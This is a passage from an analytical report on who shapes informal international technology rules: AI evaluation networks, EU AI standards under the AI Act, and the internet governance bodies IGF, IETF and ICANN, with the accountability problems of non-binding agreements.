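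The breakdown of the UN expert group in 2017 also led to new informal texts elsewhere. France promoted one of them, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which was launched in 2018 with support from Microsoft and others. (It is separate from the 2026 Paris Call on AI.) Companies, technical experts and non-governmental organisations chaired the working groups that later elaborated its norms, a role that no UN cyber group had given them. The United States signed only in 2021, unusually endorsing a text that others had launched.

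The Paris Call brought more kinds of participants into the debate but had much less effect on who negotiates at the UN. Sukumar and colleagues credit such initiatives with a modest push towards more private participation there. The objections of 2026 suggest that even this gain is fragile.

The Tallinn Manuals are further removed from governments. They are private studies, mainly by academics, of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. They are not binding, but states have often cited them or aligned their own legal positions with them. Sukumar and colleagues say this is partly because states chose not to refer the question to the International Law Commission. A small group of scholars thus gained influence over how governments interpret law that already binds countries, including those that had no part in the manuals.

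## Policy communities: access through expertise

Governments cite the Tallinn Manuals because they regard the authors as experts, although those authors have no vote at the UN. Experts routinely have this kind of influence in many technical fields, because policy communities draft the rules. Outsiders can join these communities without a head of government's invitation, but they need the right knowledge and usually an employer who will pay for their time.

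### Four kinds of network

Marsh and Rhodes give the standard account of a *policy community* in *Policy Networks in British Government* (1992). Such a community has a small, stable membership with shared values, and it deliberately excludes some groups. Its members deal with each other often, and they bargain because each controls something the others need, such as technical knowledge, money or legal authority.

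An *issue network* is much looser than a policy community. Heclo used the term in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978) for American policy debates in which people constantly came and went and nobody was clearly in control. A campaign group can enter an issue network by publishing a good report, but may then find no stable group to persuade.

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) defines an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy goal. A chemical company's lobbyist and an environment official who disagree about whether a chemical is harmful can belong to the same policy community, but could hardly belong to the same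 epistemic community.

In a *transgovernmental network*, parts of different governments deal directly with one another without close control by their leaders, as Keohane and Nye described in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974). People belong because of the office they hold, whatever they believe. The Basel Committee is the usual example. Anne-Marie Slaughter later became the best-known defender of such networks.

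Real groups often fit more than one description. Government institutes that test AI models form a transgovernmental network and may become an epistemic community if they agree on what counts as a valid test. A standards committee in which companies and officials meet for years is closer to a policy community.

### The case for small expert circles

Specialists who expect to meet again have a reason to be candid, because anyone who misleads the others will lose their trust for years. They also share a vocabulary. People who test AI models, for example, know that "elicitation" means trying to get a model's best performance, so they can go straight to arguing about how much elicitation a test needs. Specialists can also spot technical mistakes that diplomats would probably miss.

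Haas adds that governments facing an unfamiliar problem may not know their own interests until experts explain the problem. In an earlier study of Mediterranean pollution, Haas argued that governments supported stronger controls once scientists from the network had gained influence in their ministries. Expert networks can therefore help countries that would have little influence in ordinary bargaining, provided those countries have some of the experts.

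The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a recent test of these claims. It links government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator.

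The members have worked fairly quickly. Around the launch, they announced a first joint testing exercise, a statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to the American standards agency NIST. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement two months later. In July 2026 they published their first best-practice guidance, for outside organisations that evaluate AI models.

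Some of this agreement was easy to reach. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the eight points, including that evaluations need clear objectives and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The members left harder matters on a list of five open questions, including how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The July guidance goes into more detail, for example on the settings that make two evaluations comparable.

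The members did not all start from the same position. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on existing publications, most notably NIST's AI 800-2. NIST (2026) had already reported that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, including AI 800-2, then a draft open for public comment. NIST added that the institute would keep advocating US interests in the network. An organisation in a non-member country that wanted to change the guidance might have done best to comment on the American draft. Smaller members have also done some of the writing, with the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each publishing a paper on one of the open questions.

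In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to engage countries "at all levels of development" and to share information and technical tools. Companies and civil society groups have attended events held alongside the members' meetings. But as of July 2026, the network's members were still the ten that launched it. None is from Latin America, Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs.

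Expertise alone did not decide who joined the network of AI safety institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy were potential members, having signed the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement. Two American cabinet secretaries then announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. This was closer to how a club admits members than to selection by expertise. Kenya's admission also brought in a kind of country the network would otherwise have lacked, while Germany and Italy at least have indirect representation through the EU.

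### How expertise narrows access without a rule

Suppose a patients' organisation wants a say in a technical standard for AI that helps doctors make diagnoses. No rule bars it from taking part, so it looks for someone to represent it.

The cost of attending meetings soon limits access through expertise. A committee may work on a text for several years, with formal and informal meetings in different cities. In *Rethinking Participation in Global Governance* (2022), a study of finance and health bodies, Pauwelyn, Maggetti and colleagues conclude that successful participants usually need dedicated staff who make a career of one regulatory subject and remember what happened at earlier meetings. Participants who join by video avoid the airfare but still have to pay these staff.

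Language is another difficulty. When a committee works in English, fluent speakers can propose new wording while others are still working out what the current text means. Pauwelyn and colleagues found that language hampered developing countries on the board of the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, even though they had the same formal opportunities as donor countries.

The organisation also has to find a representative whom the others accept as an expert, though not necessarily an expert on the subject. SC 42 is the AI committee run jointly by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that its members mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI, because they are general standards organisations. They do know how to produce a standard. People mostly learn that by sitting on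 committees, so people already on them have an advantage over a newcomer who may know more about AI.

By the time the representative arrives, somebody has probably written a draft. The draft sets the text's subject and terms, and later comments tend to adjust it. Even a large country can arrive too late. China joined the Basel Committee in 2009, when work on the Basel III banking rules was already far advanced, and Pauwelyn and colleagues found less sign of Chinese influence there than in the other finance bodies they examined.

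Finally, someone has to keep paying for the time this work takes. A company can treat it as a business expense, since a badly worded standard may cost it far more than a salary. The patients' organisation has to take the money from its other work, and each patient who would benefit has little reason to contribute.

Modest differences at each of these five hurdles can add up to a large one. Suppose 60 companies and 40 civil society groups want to help write a standard, and each hurdle lets through 90% of the remaining companies but only 70% of the remaining groups. About 35 companies and 7 groups are left at the end, so the groups' share has fallen from 40% to about 16%.

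The figures are invented, and they assume that each hurdle excludes different organisations. If lack of money causes all five exclusions, the same groups would fail every time, leaving 54 companies and 28 groups, and the groups' share would be 34%. A grant could solve most of that problem, but it would do less for a group that can pay but joins after the draft is written.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

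The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021, does this work. Companies do not have to use the standards, but once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

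The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter opening an inquiry into the committee's work, points out that following such standards can in practice be the only way for a company to show compliance. It also cites a ruling by the EU's highest court that these standards form part of EU law. A seat in JTC 21 therefore gives its holder more influence than the standards' voluntary status suggests.

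The committee's list of participants is not public. The best available breakdown comes from a campaign group that is critical of corporate lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members:

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia | about 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | about 13 | 9% |
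| Others | about 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows and reports that 55% of members represent corporate interests. That figure depends on whom the consultants work for, which they often do not disclose. Several people told the group that experts who seemed unconnected had backed the same point and later turned out to be working for the same large technology companies. The true corporate share could be between 38% and 55%, or a little higher if companies fund some of the academics.

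Companies also differ from one another. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei's four representatives were the whole Chinese presence. A small European firm that buys AI models may want different rules from the company that sells them, so a corporate majority does not always vote or argue the same way.

Formally, national standards bodies vote, not individual experts. CEN and CENELEC's *Understanding the standardization process* (2024) explains that each body sends up to three delegates, while European partner organisations and the Commission only observe. More than 20 countries take part in JTC 21, according to the Council of the EU. Each country forms its position in a national "mirror committee", which is supposed to find a consensus among domestic interested parties.

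This makes a wide spread of countries less reassuring than it sounds, because a multinational company can join the mirror committees of several countries at once. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained figures for three national bodies and found that 56% of experts in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands were corporate. It also reported that Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. A European consumer or trade union federation, by contrast, has no vote in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC tell partner organisations that their members still need to work through the national bodies, whose participants decide the votes. A federation with members in 20 countries would need 20 people to do this in every country.

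The Commission denies that it has neglected the problem. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that inclusiveness was a priority, and it helps pay for some non-profit organisations to attend. It also described the number of civil society experts as exceptionally high for a standards process. If so, most other committees have a civil society share below 9%. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

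Outsiders still find it hard to check any of this. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission replied in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in the committee, where they advise on the law and monitor the drafts but do not write the text.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that JTC 21 can also adopt standards directly from ISO and IEC, whose SC 42 has worked on AI since 2018. An organisation that concentrated on Brussels could therefore find that another committee had written the text years before. Each country has a single representative body in SC 42, and at the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's report the chair of SC 42 was a vice-president of Futurewei, Huawei's research arm. Price can also keep people from reading the finished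 standards, because the standards organisations charge for copies to fund their work.

In October 2025, with drafts running late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The boards also allowed a draft to be published without the usual final vote if national bodies had approved it at the public enquiry stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the move.

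National bodies kept one vote and the public could still comment, but choosing people who were "already active" favours those who had the resources to take part earlier. The episode also weakens the claim that expert communities are quick. JTC 21 had existed for more than four years, and the boards tried to speed it up by involving fewer people. The AI evaluation network finished its guidance sooner, but it had only ten members and no law depended on the result.

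### Does wider consultation change the rules?

If cost and late arrival keep people out, an obvious remedy is to open more seats and invite more comments. Pauwelyn and colleagues studied what happened when international bodies in finance and health did this from about 2000 to 2020. Their cases include formal organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO), informal networks such as the Basel Committee, and private bodies that set accounting and farming standards.

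The study distinguishes between having the opportunity to speak, using it, and influencing the result. It pairs each rising power with a less powerful developing country so that its findings do not cover only rising powers. It compares Brazil with Argentina and China with Vietnam in both finance and health, and India with Bangladesh in finance and with the Philippines in health.

Opportunities to participate grew unevenly. The Basel Committee grew from 12 to 28 full members, and the Financial Stability Board has 25 member jurisdictions, compared with its predecessor's 7. Both admitted Argentina, Brazil, China and India, but not Bangladesh, the Philippines or Vietnam. Small countries gained more from health partnerships and bodies that were already open to nearly every state. Some organisations created observer or associate status, which lets newcomers in but may weaken their case for full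 membership.

Attendance rose as well. Developing countries often used the new openings, and in many cases the researchers could trace the increase to the reforms. Attendance also depended heavily on a government's money, analytical capacity and interest in the subject. Argentina, for example, sent fewer people to the WHO and the food-standards body Codex when its economy declined. Civil society groups gained much less than governments did, and in several health bodies the new openings for private participants mainly benefited companies.

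Influence is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the rules would have been without the newcomers, but the researchers found many cases in which it seems likely. Brazil pressed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for new kinds of loan, and one case study credits this pressure with leading directly to a new credit line. Argentina put tax avoidance by multinationals on the G20's agenda after the IMF and the World Bank had shown no interest. The Philippines gained influence in Codex when it could supply scientific data, including on lead in fish. Vietnam, however, remained mostly a passive rule-taker in Basel, the FATF and the main network of securities regulators.

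Most of the successes come from bodies that gave newcomers a part in the decision as well as a chance to comment. Pauwelyn and colleagues caution that this may be partly because researchers can trace a member's influence more easily than an observer's. They also found no case in which wider participation caused deadlock or much slower decisions, which is some evidence against the usual defence of small groups.

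Durkee (2024), who reviewed the book for the *American Journal of International Law*, accepts that participation rose but finds the results hard to generalise because the bodies and reforms differ greatly and the financial crisis of 2007–08 created an unusual opening for change in finance. Durkee also notes that the case studies mostly concern governments, so they offer less evidence about companies and civil society.

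Decision-makers seem to have listened to affected countries mainly because they needed their knowledge, and only rarely because they thought those countries deserved a say. Brazil had borrowed from the IMF and knew how IMF programmes worked in practice, and countries with a heavy burden of disease could tell health agencies what would work locally. This may be the most useful finding for AI standards. Bodies that write general rules have less use for local knowledge, and one of the case studies suggests that this makes them harder to influence.

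Durkee concludes that would-be participants should emphasise the expertise they can offer instead of appealing to democracy. This is sensible advice for the patients' organisation if it has records of misdiagnoses, but the committee has less reason to listen if the organisation's only claim is that its members will be affected by the results.

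## Multistakeholder forums: open admission and unequal influence

Several bodies that govern the internet have dropped most of the entry conditions that keep outsiders off AI standards committees. Participants don't need to belong to a national delegation or pay a membership fee, so a student can take part alongside government officials and Google engineers. If open admission were enough to give people influence over rules, that should be clearer in these multistakeholder forums than in any case discussed so far.

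The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual United Nations meeting where anyone who registers can discuss internet policy. It does not negotiate or adopt rules. Its sessions produce reports and short "messages" that governments and companies may use or ignore.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let different companies' equipment exchange data. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which anyone can post a draft, but a working group has to adopt it. Participants then debate the draft, mostly on public mailing lists, and revise it. According to *HTTP Cookies*, an account from 2001, a steering group of senior participants asks the whole IETF for last comments before it approves a standard. The finished text joins a numbered series, the RFCs ("requests for comments"),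 and nobody has to use it.

Working groups decide by *rough consensus* rather than by vote. The chairs judge whether the group has dealt with every objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. Suppose 100 engineers support a new format and one warns that it would overload cheap routers. The group can go ahead if the others show that it wouldn't, but if nobody can answer the objection, the 100 supporters should not be enough. This protects a newcomer with a good technical point, but it gives no weight to how many people a rule affects.

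The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates domain names. It decides, for example, which new endings may join ".com" and ".org". Working groups draft the policies for such endings, a council votes on them, and ICANN's board makes the final decision. Governments sit on an advisory committee. ICANN's policies are not international law, but the companies that run and sell domain names must follow them under their contracts.

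| Step | IGF | IETF | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Anyone may register | Anyone may join a mailing list | Anyone may comment, but voting seats belong to defined groups |
| Agenda | An advisory group that the UN appoints plans the programme, partly from public proposals | Anyone may post a draft, but a working group must adopt it | The council opens a policy process, sometimes at the board's request |
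| Drafting | Organisers summarise the sessions | Named authors write, and the working group revises | Working groups write recommendations |
| Decision | None | Chairs judge consensus and the steering group approves | The council votes, governments advise and the board decides |
| Signature | None | None | Companies sign contracts with ICANN |
| Implementation | Voluntary | Voluntary | A contractual duty |

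The IGF is the easiest of the three to join and the only one that makes no decisions. ICANN's decisions have the most force, and its rules about who votes are the most elaborate. Similarly, observers of the Council of Europe's AI treaty negotiations lost access once governments began to draft obligations. But the IETF is about as open as the IGF, and billions of people depend on its standards. An open forum can therefore make important decisions, at least when participants share a test of whether a proposal works, which they don't have in a dispute over who should control personal data.

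### Attending, writing and voting

Attendance, authorship and voting are different steps in participation. The best figures for attendance at the Internet Governance Forum are in its *IGF 2025 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2025). The IETF published a snapshot of its own community in 2025. *Global Standards, Local Voices*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, counts attendance at almost all of the IETF's first 123 meetings, and McQuistin and colleagues provide data on RFC authors.

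| What the number measures | Europe and North America | Asia | Africa | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part in the 2025 Forum | 55% | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| People who answered the IETF's 2025 survey | 77% | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Attendance at IETF meetings, up to 2025 | 70% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Authors of RFCs published in 2020 | 84% | 14% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The UN's Western group, in the first row, includes Australia and New Zealand. About a tenth of the IETF's attendance records have no region, and McQuistin and colleagues had locations for only about 70% of authors. Still, Africa's share is about 28 times as high at the Forum as among RFC authors. Exclusion can't account for the whole difference, since many Africans interested in internet policy may not want to write technical standards, but it is also much easier to attend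 a discussion than to become an author.

More than 9,400 people took part in the 2025 Forum, 3,435 of them on site in Lillestrøm, Norway. Civil society made up 32% of participants, governments 27%, companies 19% and the technical community 15%. The Western group's share was 50%, or 63% in a second set of Forum statistics that probably covers only those who travelled to Norway. In 2024, when the Forum met in Riyadh, governments were the largest group (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), so the host country may have a large effect on who attends.

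Companies are much more prominent at the IETF, where 53% of survey respondents worked in business and 9% in civil society. They seem to send more people to forums where participants write something that affects their products.

Counts of authors show the same pattern. The IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* listed about 2,400 authors of documents, mostly drafts, over the year to April 2024. Cisco had 161 of them, or 6.8%. Huawei appears under several names, and the two most common have 94 and 98 authors. If nobody is listed under both, Huawei had about 8%, more than Cisco. China Mobile had 61 authors and Juniper Networks 59. Among campaign groups, ARTICLE 19 had one author, and the American Civil Liberties Union had one under each of two spellings, possibly the same person.

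The IETF's five-year figures by country attribute about 26% of authors to China and another 26% to the European Union, but they are less reliable because the country of 42% of authors is unknown. A high share of drafts also does not mean a high share of standards, since participants submitted 3,274 drafts in 2025 and the IETF community published 208 RFCs.

McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten most common employers supplied 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Over the same period, North America's share of authors fell from 75% to 44%. So authorship spread across more of the world while becoming more concentrated in a few large organisations. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of participation, including emails and meetings, up to 2023. It describes the concentration of participation as "(very) roughly stable", although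 fewer organisations now write documents.

Authors also depend on the people who judge consensus. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) reports that working group chairs make up 6–10% of active participants. Area directors, who supervise the chairs and sit on the steering group, make up less than 1%. A committee of volunteers selects the directors. Its members are chosen by lot, with a limit on how many may come from one company. These rules make it harder for one employer to take over the leadership, but volunteers usually qualify through recent attendance, which favours people who can keep attending.

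ICANN's voting rules show who has influence better than a headcount does. Its council for generic domain names has two houses. One has seven voting members, six of whom represent the companies that run and sell domain names. The other has thirteen: six for other commercial interests, six for non-commercial groups and one independent appointee. The bylaws require at least a majority in each house to pass a policy recommendation. Four members of the first house can therefore block one, but the six non-commercial members can't do so on their own, because the other seven members of their house form a majority. The distribution of seats shows formal power but gives little indication of who drafts policy.

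### The case for direct participation

Supporters of these forums argue that internet rules affect people directly and across borders, often without any decision by their own government. That government may also represent them badly, particularly if it censors or monitors them. People should therefore be able to speak for themselves where others write the rules. A forum that admits them includes more kinds of affected people than a conference of states. Like Guruparan's case for soft law, however, this argument assumes that people who are free to attend will attend and influence the wording.

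Durkee (2026), in *Privatising International (Organizations) Law*, distinguishes two ways of justifying the role of private actors in international organisations. One appeals to representation, meaning democratic participation and accountability, and the other to results. The distinction also fits the internet bodies. The IGF has to rely mostly on representation, since it produces no rules. The IETF can point to standards that work, whoever wrote them. But this doesn't answer a complaint that hardly any of the authors are African, because that complaint is about who had a say in the standards, not their quality.

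### Companies can afford to stay

RFCs published in 2020 took a median of 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 in 2001. A group that wants to follow one standard from start to finish may therefore have to pay someone for more than three years. Companies can justify that expense more easily than campaign groups can, as is also true on AI standards committees.

Brazil's experience shows how much attendance depends on funding. Silva and colleagues report that Brazilian attendance peaked while two travel programmes were running. When the IETF met in Buenos Aires, 23 Brazilians came in person, the most at any meeting they studied. At a later meeting in Montreal, a new scheme from Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, paid for 18 of the 25 Brazilians who took part. Most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have had fewer than five recorded participants in the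 IETF's 39 years.

People who stay in the IETF tend to be satisfied with it. In its 2025 community survey, regular participants strongly agreed that they could share their views in working groups. Respondents also rated how likely they were to recommend taking part. The share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics was 42% among regular participants and −2.9% among new ones. The newcomers' score has been below zero for several years, though they may just need time to learn how the IETF works.

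A large company can also shape a standard before the IETF sees it. Google put QUIC, a protocol for faster connections, into use before bringing it to the IETF. It had done the same with the forerunner of HTTP/2, which browsers use to fetch web pages. *Collaboration in the IETF*, by Welzl, Oepen and colleagues, asks whether companies that "shoot first, discuss later" still collaborate in any real sense. The QUIC working group spent about five years on the protocol and replaced Google's encryption handshake with a common standard. But Google had already chosen the problem and the starting point, and few others have a popular browser that would let them do the same.

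In a 2020 open letter reported by The Register (2020), critics also objected that a working group's chair and its area director could work for the same employer, and asked for a separate body to hear appeals. The IETF has since made some changes on related points. *Temporal Network Analysis* finds that the share of chairs has risen and suggests that participants increasingly want at least two per group, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

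Defenders reply that the companies are rivals and check one another. Microsoft's and Nokia's shares of RFC authors fell as Huawei's and Google's rose, and in recent years about 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before. Anyone can read the mailing lists, and 43% of registrations for IETF meetings in 2025 were remote. This is good evidence against permanent control by one company, but weaker evidence that people outside the industry have influence, because rivals may share interests such as collecting more data about users. Knowing an author's employer may also not be enough to tell who funds the work. At a 2021 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), researchers proposed tracing "indirect" affiliations through funding.

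An older evaluation was much harsher about multistakeholder bodies outside internet governance. *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, published in 2020 by the non-profit MSI Integrity, examined 40 initiatives that set standards for corporate conduct, such as the Forest Stewardship Council. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people whose rights companies had harmed. Few of them gave those people a seat on the governing body. MSI Integrity did think the initiatives could be useful for dialogue and building trust.

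Those initiatives were meant to police companies, so the verdict is mainly a warning to anyone who hopes to turn a multistakeholder forum into a regulator. It does not apply directly to the IETF, where engineers find out fairly soon whether a standard works. It also doesn't count against the IGF, which only attempts the dialogue that MSI Integrity thought such bodies could do well.

Later research gives little reason to equate participation with influence. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, cites an estimate that the share of international organisations giving private actors some form of access rose from 56% in 1990 to more than 90% two decades later. Daugirdas adds that showing these actors are present is easier than measuring their impact.

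### Whom does civil society represent?

Nobody elects the campaign groups that attend these forums. In the early 2000s, developing countries complained that some non-governmental organisations, especially from richer countries, had a stronger voice at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank than many small states. Attendance at the Forum gives this worry some support. More than 70% of participants in 2025 came from developed countries, and civil society made up 39% of these participants, compared with 27% of those from developing countries.

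Campaign groups can answer that they contribute evidence and arguments and don't claim to vote for anyone else. A report on how a rule affects blind users is useful even if no blind user elected its author. This defence works well at the IGF, where nobody votes, but less well at ICANN, where six council members vote on behalf of non-commercial groups.

Governments are not always representative either. Daugirdas cites 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, so a conference of states would include many governments that were not freely elected. This weakens the case for leaving everything to governments, but it doesn't make a London campaign group representative of people in Lagos. The Forum's more than 170 national, regional and youth versions may do more to widen participation, because people can take part in them without travelling abroad. Their effect on the global agenda is hard to judge.

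The Forum has also tried to bring in people from poorer countries. In 2025 it paid travel support to 130 people, fewer than 4% of those on site, and 33 remote hubs, most of them in Africa, let groups follow the sessions together. Participants at the closing session still raised concerns about the cost of attending for young people from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Taking Stock*.

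### Governments that would rather have a vote

Many governments of developing countries would prefer to settle internet policy in bodies where states decide. Fiji has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States, but its influence at the IETF depends on whether any Fijian engineers have time to take part.

Daugirdas finds that developing countries' governments have consistently been warier of private actors than richer ones have. States that emerged from colonial rule value sovereignty highly and tend to think that any influence corporations gain reduces their own. At the World Health Organization, for example, the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor by 2012, and the foundation, not member states, chose nearly all the projects it funded. Developing countries then led the campaign for rules on how the organisation deals with private actors.

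A dispute over the domain ending ".amazon" shows why an advisory role may not satisfy such governments. Brazil, Peru and other countries objected when the company Amazon applied for it. In 2013 ICANN's governmental committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it the next year. Amazon won before an independent review panel in 2017, and in 2019 the board let the application proceed although the governments had not agreed to terms.

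Authoritarian governments have a further reason to keep civil society out, because domestic opponents could use an international forum to criticise them. This motive is distinct from the concern about sovereignty, although both lead governments to ask for state-led bodies. For example, a democracy that distrusts Amazon may be happy to hear from its own campaigners.

Defenders of open forums doubt that a vote would help small states as much as those states hope. A government still needs staff who understand the subject, and even in the open UN talks on cyber norms, fewer than half of the members spoke at any session. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) adds that countries need not choose between the multistakeholder and multilateral models. A government can consult companies and civil society at home, or include them in its delegation, and then negotiate with other states.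 Brazil has done something like this through CGI.br since 2003. This gives people a route into state-led talks only if their government wants to listen. Global Partners Digital also concedes that access can bring little influence. More than 200 non-state organisations and companies had observer status in the talks on the UN cybercrime treaty but had little opportunity to change the text.

### A permanent Forum

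The two camps met again in December 2025, when the UN reviewed twenty years of work since its World Summit on the Information Society, which led to the creation of the IGF. The General Assembly adopted the outcome of the review by consensus despite procedural concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the Forum, which had previously depended on temporary mandates, permanent, with a secretariat inside the UN. The Assembly acknowledged that weak institutions and a lack of money and technical capacity keep many developing countries from participating fully, and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. It also called on the Forum to establish a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

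Each side could find something it wanted in the WSIS+20 text. The General Assembly stated that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", but a summary from RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, describes the outcome as favouring a multilateral, or government-led, approach. Kamau reports in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* that African governments welcomed the permanent Forum. So not all Global South governments see the multistakeholder model as a threat, though the Forum is probably easier to welcome because it can't overrule anyone.

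The dialogue among governments has been the most disputed part of the reforms since then. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), from the organisation that manages Germany's ".de" domain, reports that experts meeting in New York in April made 68 recommendations. They proposed adapting the Forum's existing high-level sessions instead of creating a separate track for governments. They were concerned that a separate track could in time turn the Forum into an intergovernmental body with a mandate to negotiate, which some governments have wanted since 2005.

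The experts also wanted the Forum to produce more usable results without negotiating them. Four new policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and infrastructure, are to work throughout the year, and the experts asked the Forum to coordinate with other UN processes, including the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These changes could give participants more influence over rules that others write. They could also make the Forum less open in practice, because year-round work is easier for people whose employers pay for it and because governments may take more interest in who writes the networks' reports if people start to act on them.

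The Forum is due to meet in Nairobi on 14–18 December 2026. Its Kenyan hosts proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence" as the theme, and DENIC reports that some advisory group members objected to the word "governing" because it sounded too much like "government". African attendance will probably rise, as Latin American attendance did when the IETF met in Buenos Aires.

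## Who can hold the authors of non-binding rules to account?

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Pauwelyn and colleagues quote a similar definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. A campaigner at the Internet Governance Forum can criticise a minister or a company from the floor, but neither has to reply, so the chance to speak is not enough to hold them to account.

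Judging whether anyone is accountable for a rule requires knowing who must answer for it, to whom, by what standard, and what happens if the answer is poor. Suppose a finance minister agrees a banking code at a private meeting abroad. The minister answers to parliament, which can compare the code with the government's stated policy and vote the minister out. That power is of little use if parliament never learns of the code.

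Accountability and inclusion can exist without each other. In the earlier example of three states drafting a satellite code, suppose one state's minister has to defend the code before a committee that can cut the space budget. That minister is accountable, even though nobody outside the three governments helped write the code. Suppose instead that the three states invite every affected country, satellite operators and astronomers to help draft it. The drafting is inclusive, but nobody is accountable if no one can demand an explanation from the drafters or replace them when the code fails to prevent collisions.

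Pauwelyn and colleagues prefer a broader definition, under which a body must also take people's interests into account before it decides. That definition may help in designing institutions, but it makes it harder to notice when a body consults widely and then answers to no one.

### Insiders and affected outsiders

People have grounds to demand an answer from rule-writers if they gave the rule-writers their power, as voters and parliaments do, or if the rule affects them. The people who grant the power are often not the people affected. For example, a drug regulator that helps write international testing guidelines answers to its own government. A patient in a country that applies the guidelines but had no part in writing them cannot question the regulator or dismiss anyone responsible.

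Pauwelyn and colleagues think this gap is probably the most serious accountability problem in informal international lawmaking. It is hard to close because "everyone affected" is too vague a group to hold a hearing. Outsiders mostly have to rely on weaker sanctions, such as publicly embarrassing the rule-makers, complaining to their peers or refusing to buy a product.

Even the insiders' claim is less secure than it looks, because a government can choose a legal form that its legislature has no routine way to examine.

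### How a non-binding text avoids checks at home

In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the binding agreements that presidents make without the Senate. Federal agencies also needed the State Department's approval before they negotiated a binding agreement and again before they concluded it. Neither requirement covered non-binding agreements. Since September 2023 the department has had to report some of them to Congress, but agencies still don't need its approval to conclude one. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) quote an official at the Federal Trade Commission whose office consulted the department by email anyway. The department either approved the text or suggested changing "shall" to "intend to".

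Governments sometimes choose a non-binding agreement to avoid the legislature. When a congressman asked in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days before ratifying it, but this rule doesn't cover non-binding memoranda. In 2022 the government used a memorandum for its plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. A House of Lords committee held an inquiry, but no statute gave Parliament time to examine the text first. A year earlier, the same committee had asked for reports on significant non-binding agreements, including any with human-rights implications.

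Germany's federal ministries have a standing instruction to ask whether they really need an international agreement or could achieve the same goal with an understanding that falls short of one. This pushes officials towards the form with fewer checks. They are then supposed to send the draft to the Foreign Ministry, which softens any wording typical of treaties.

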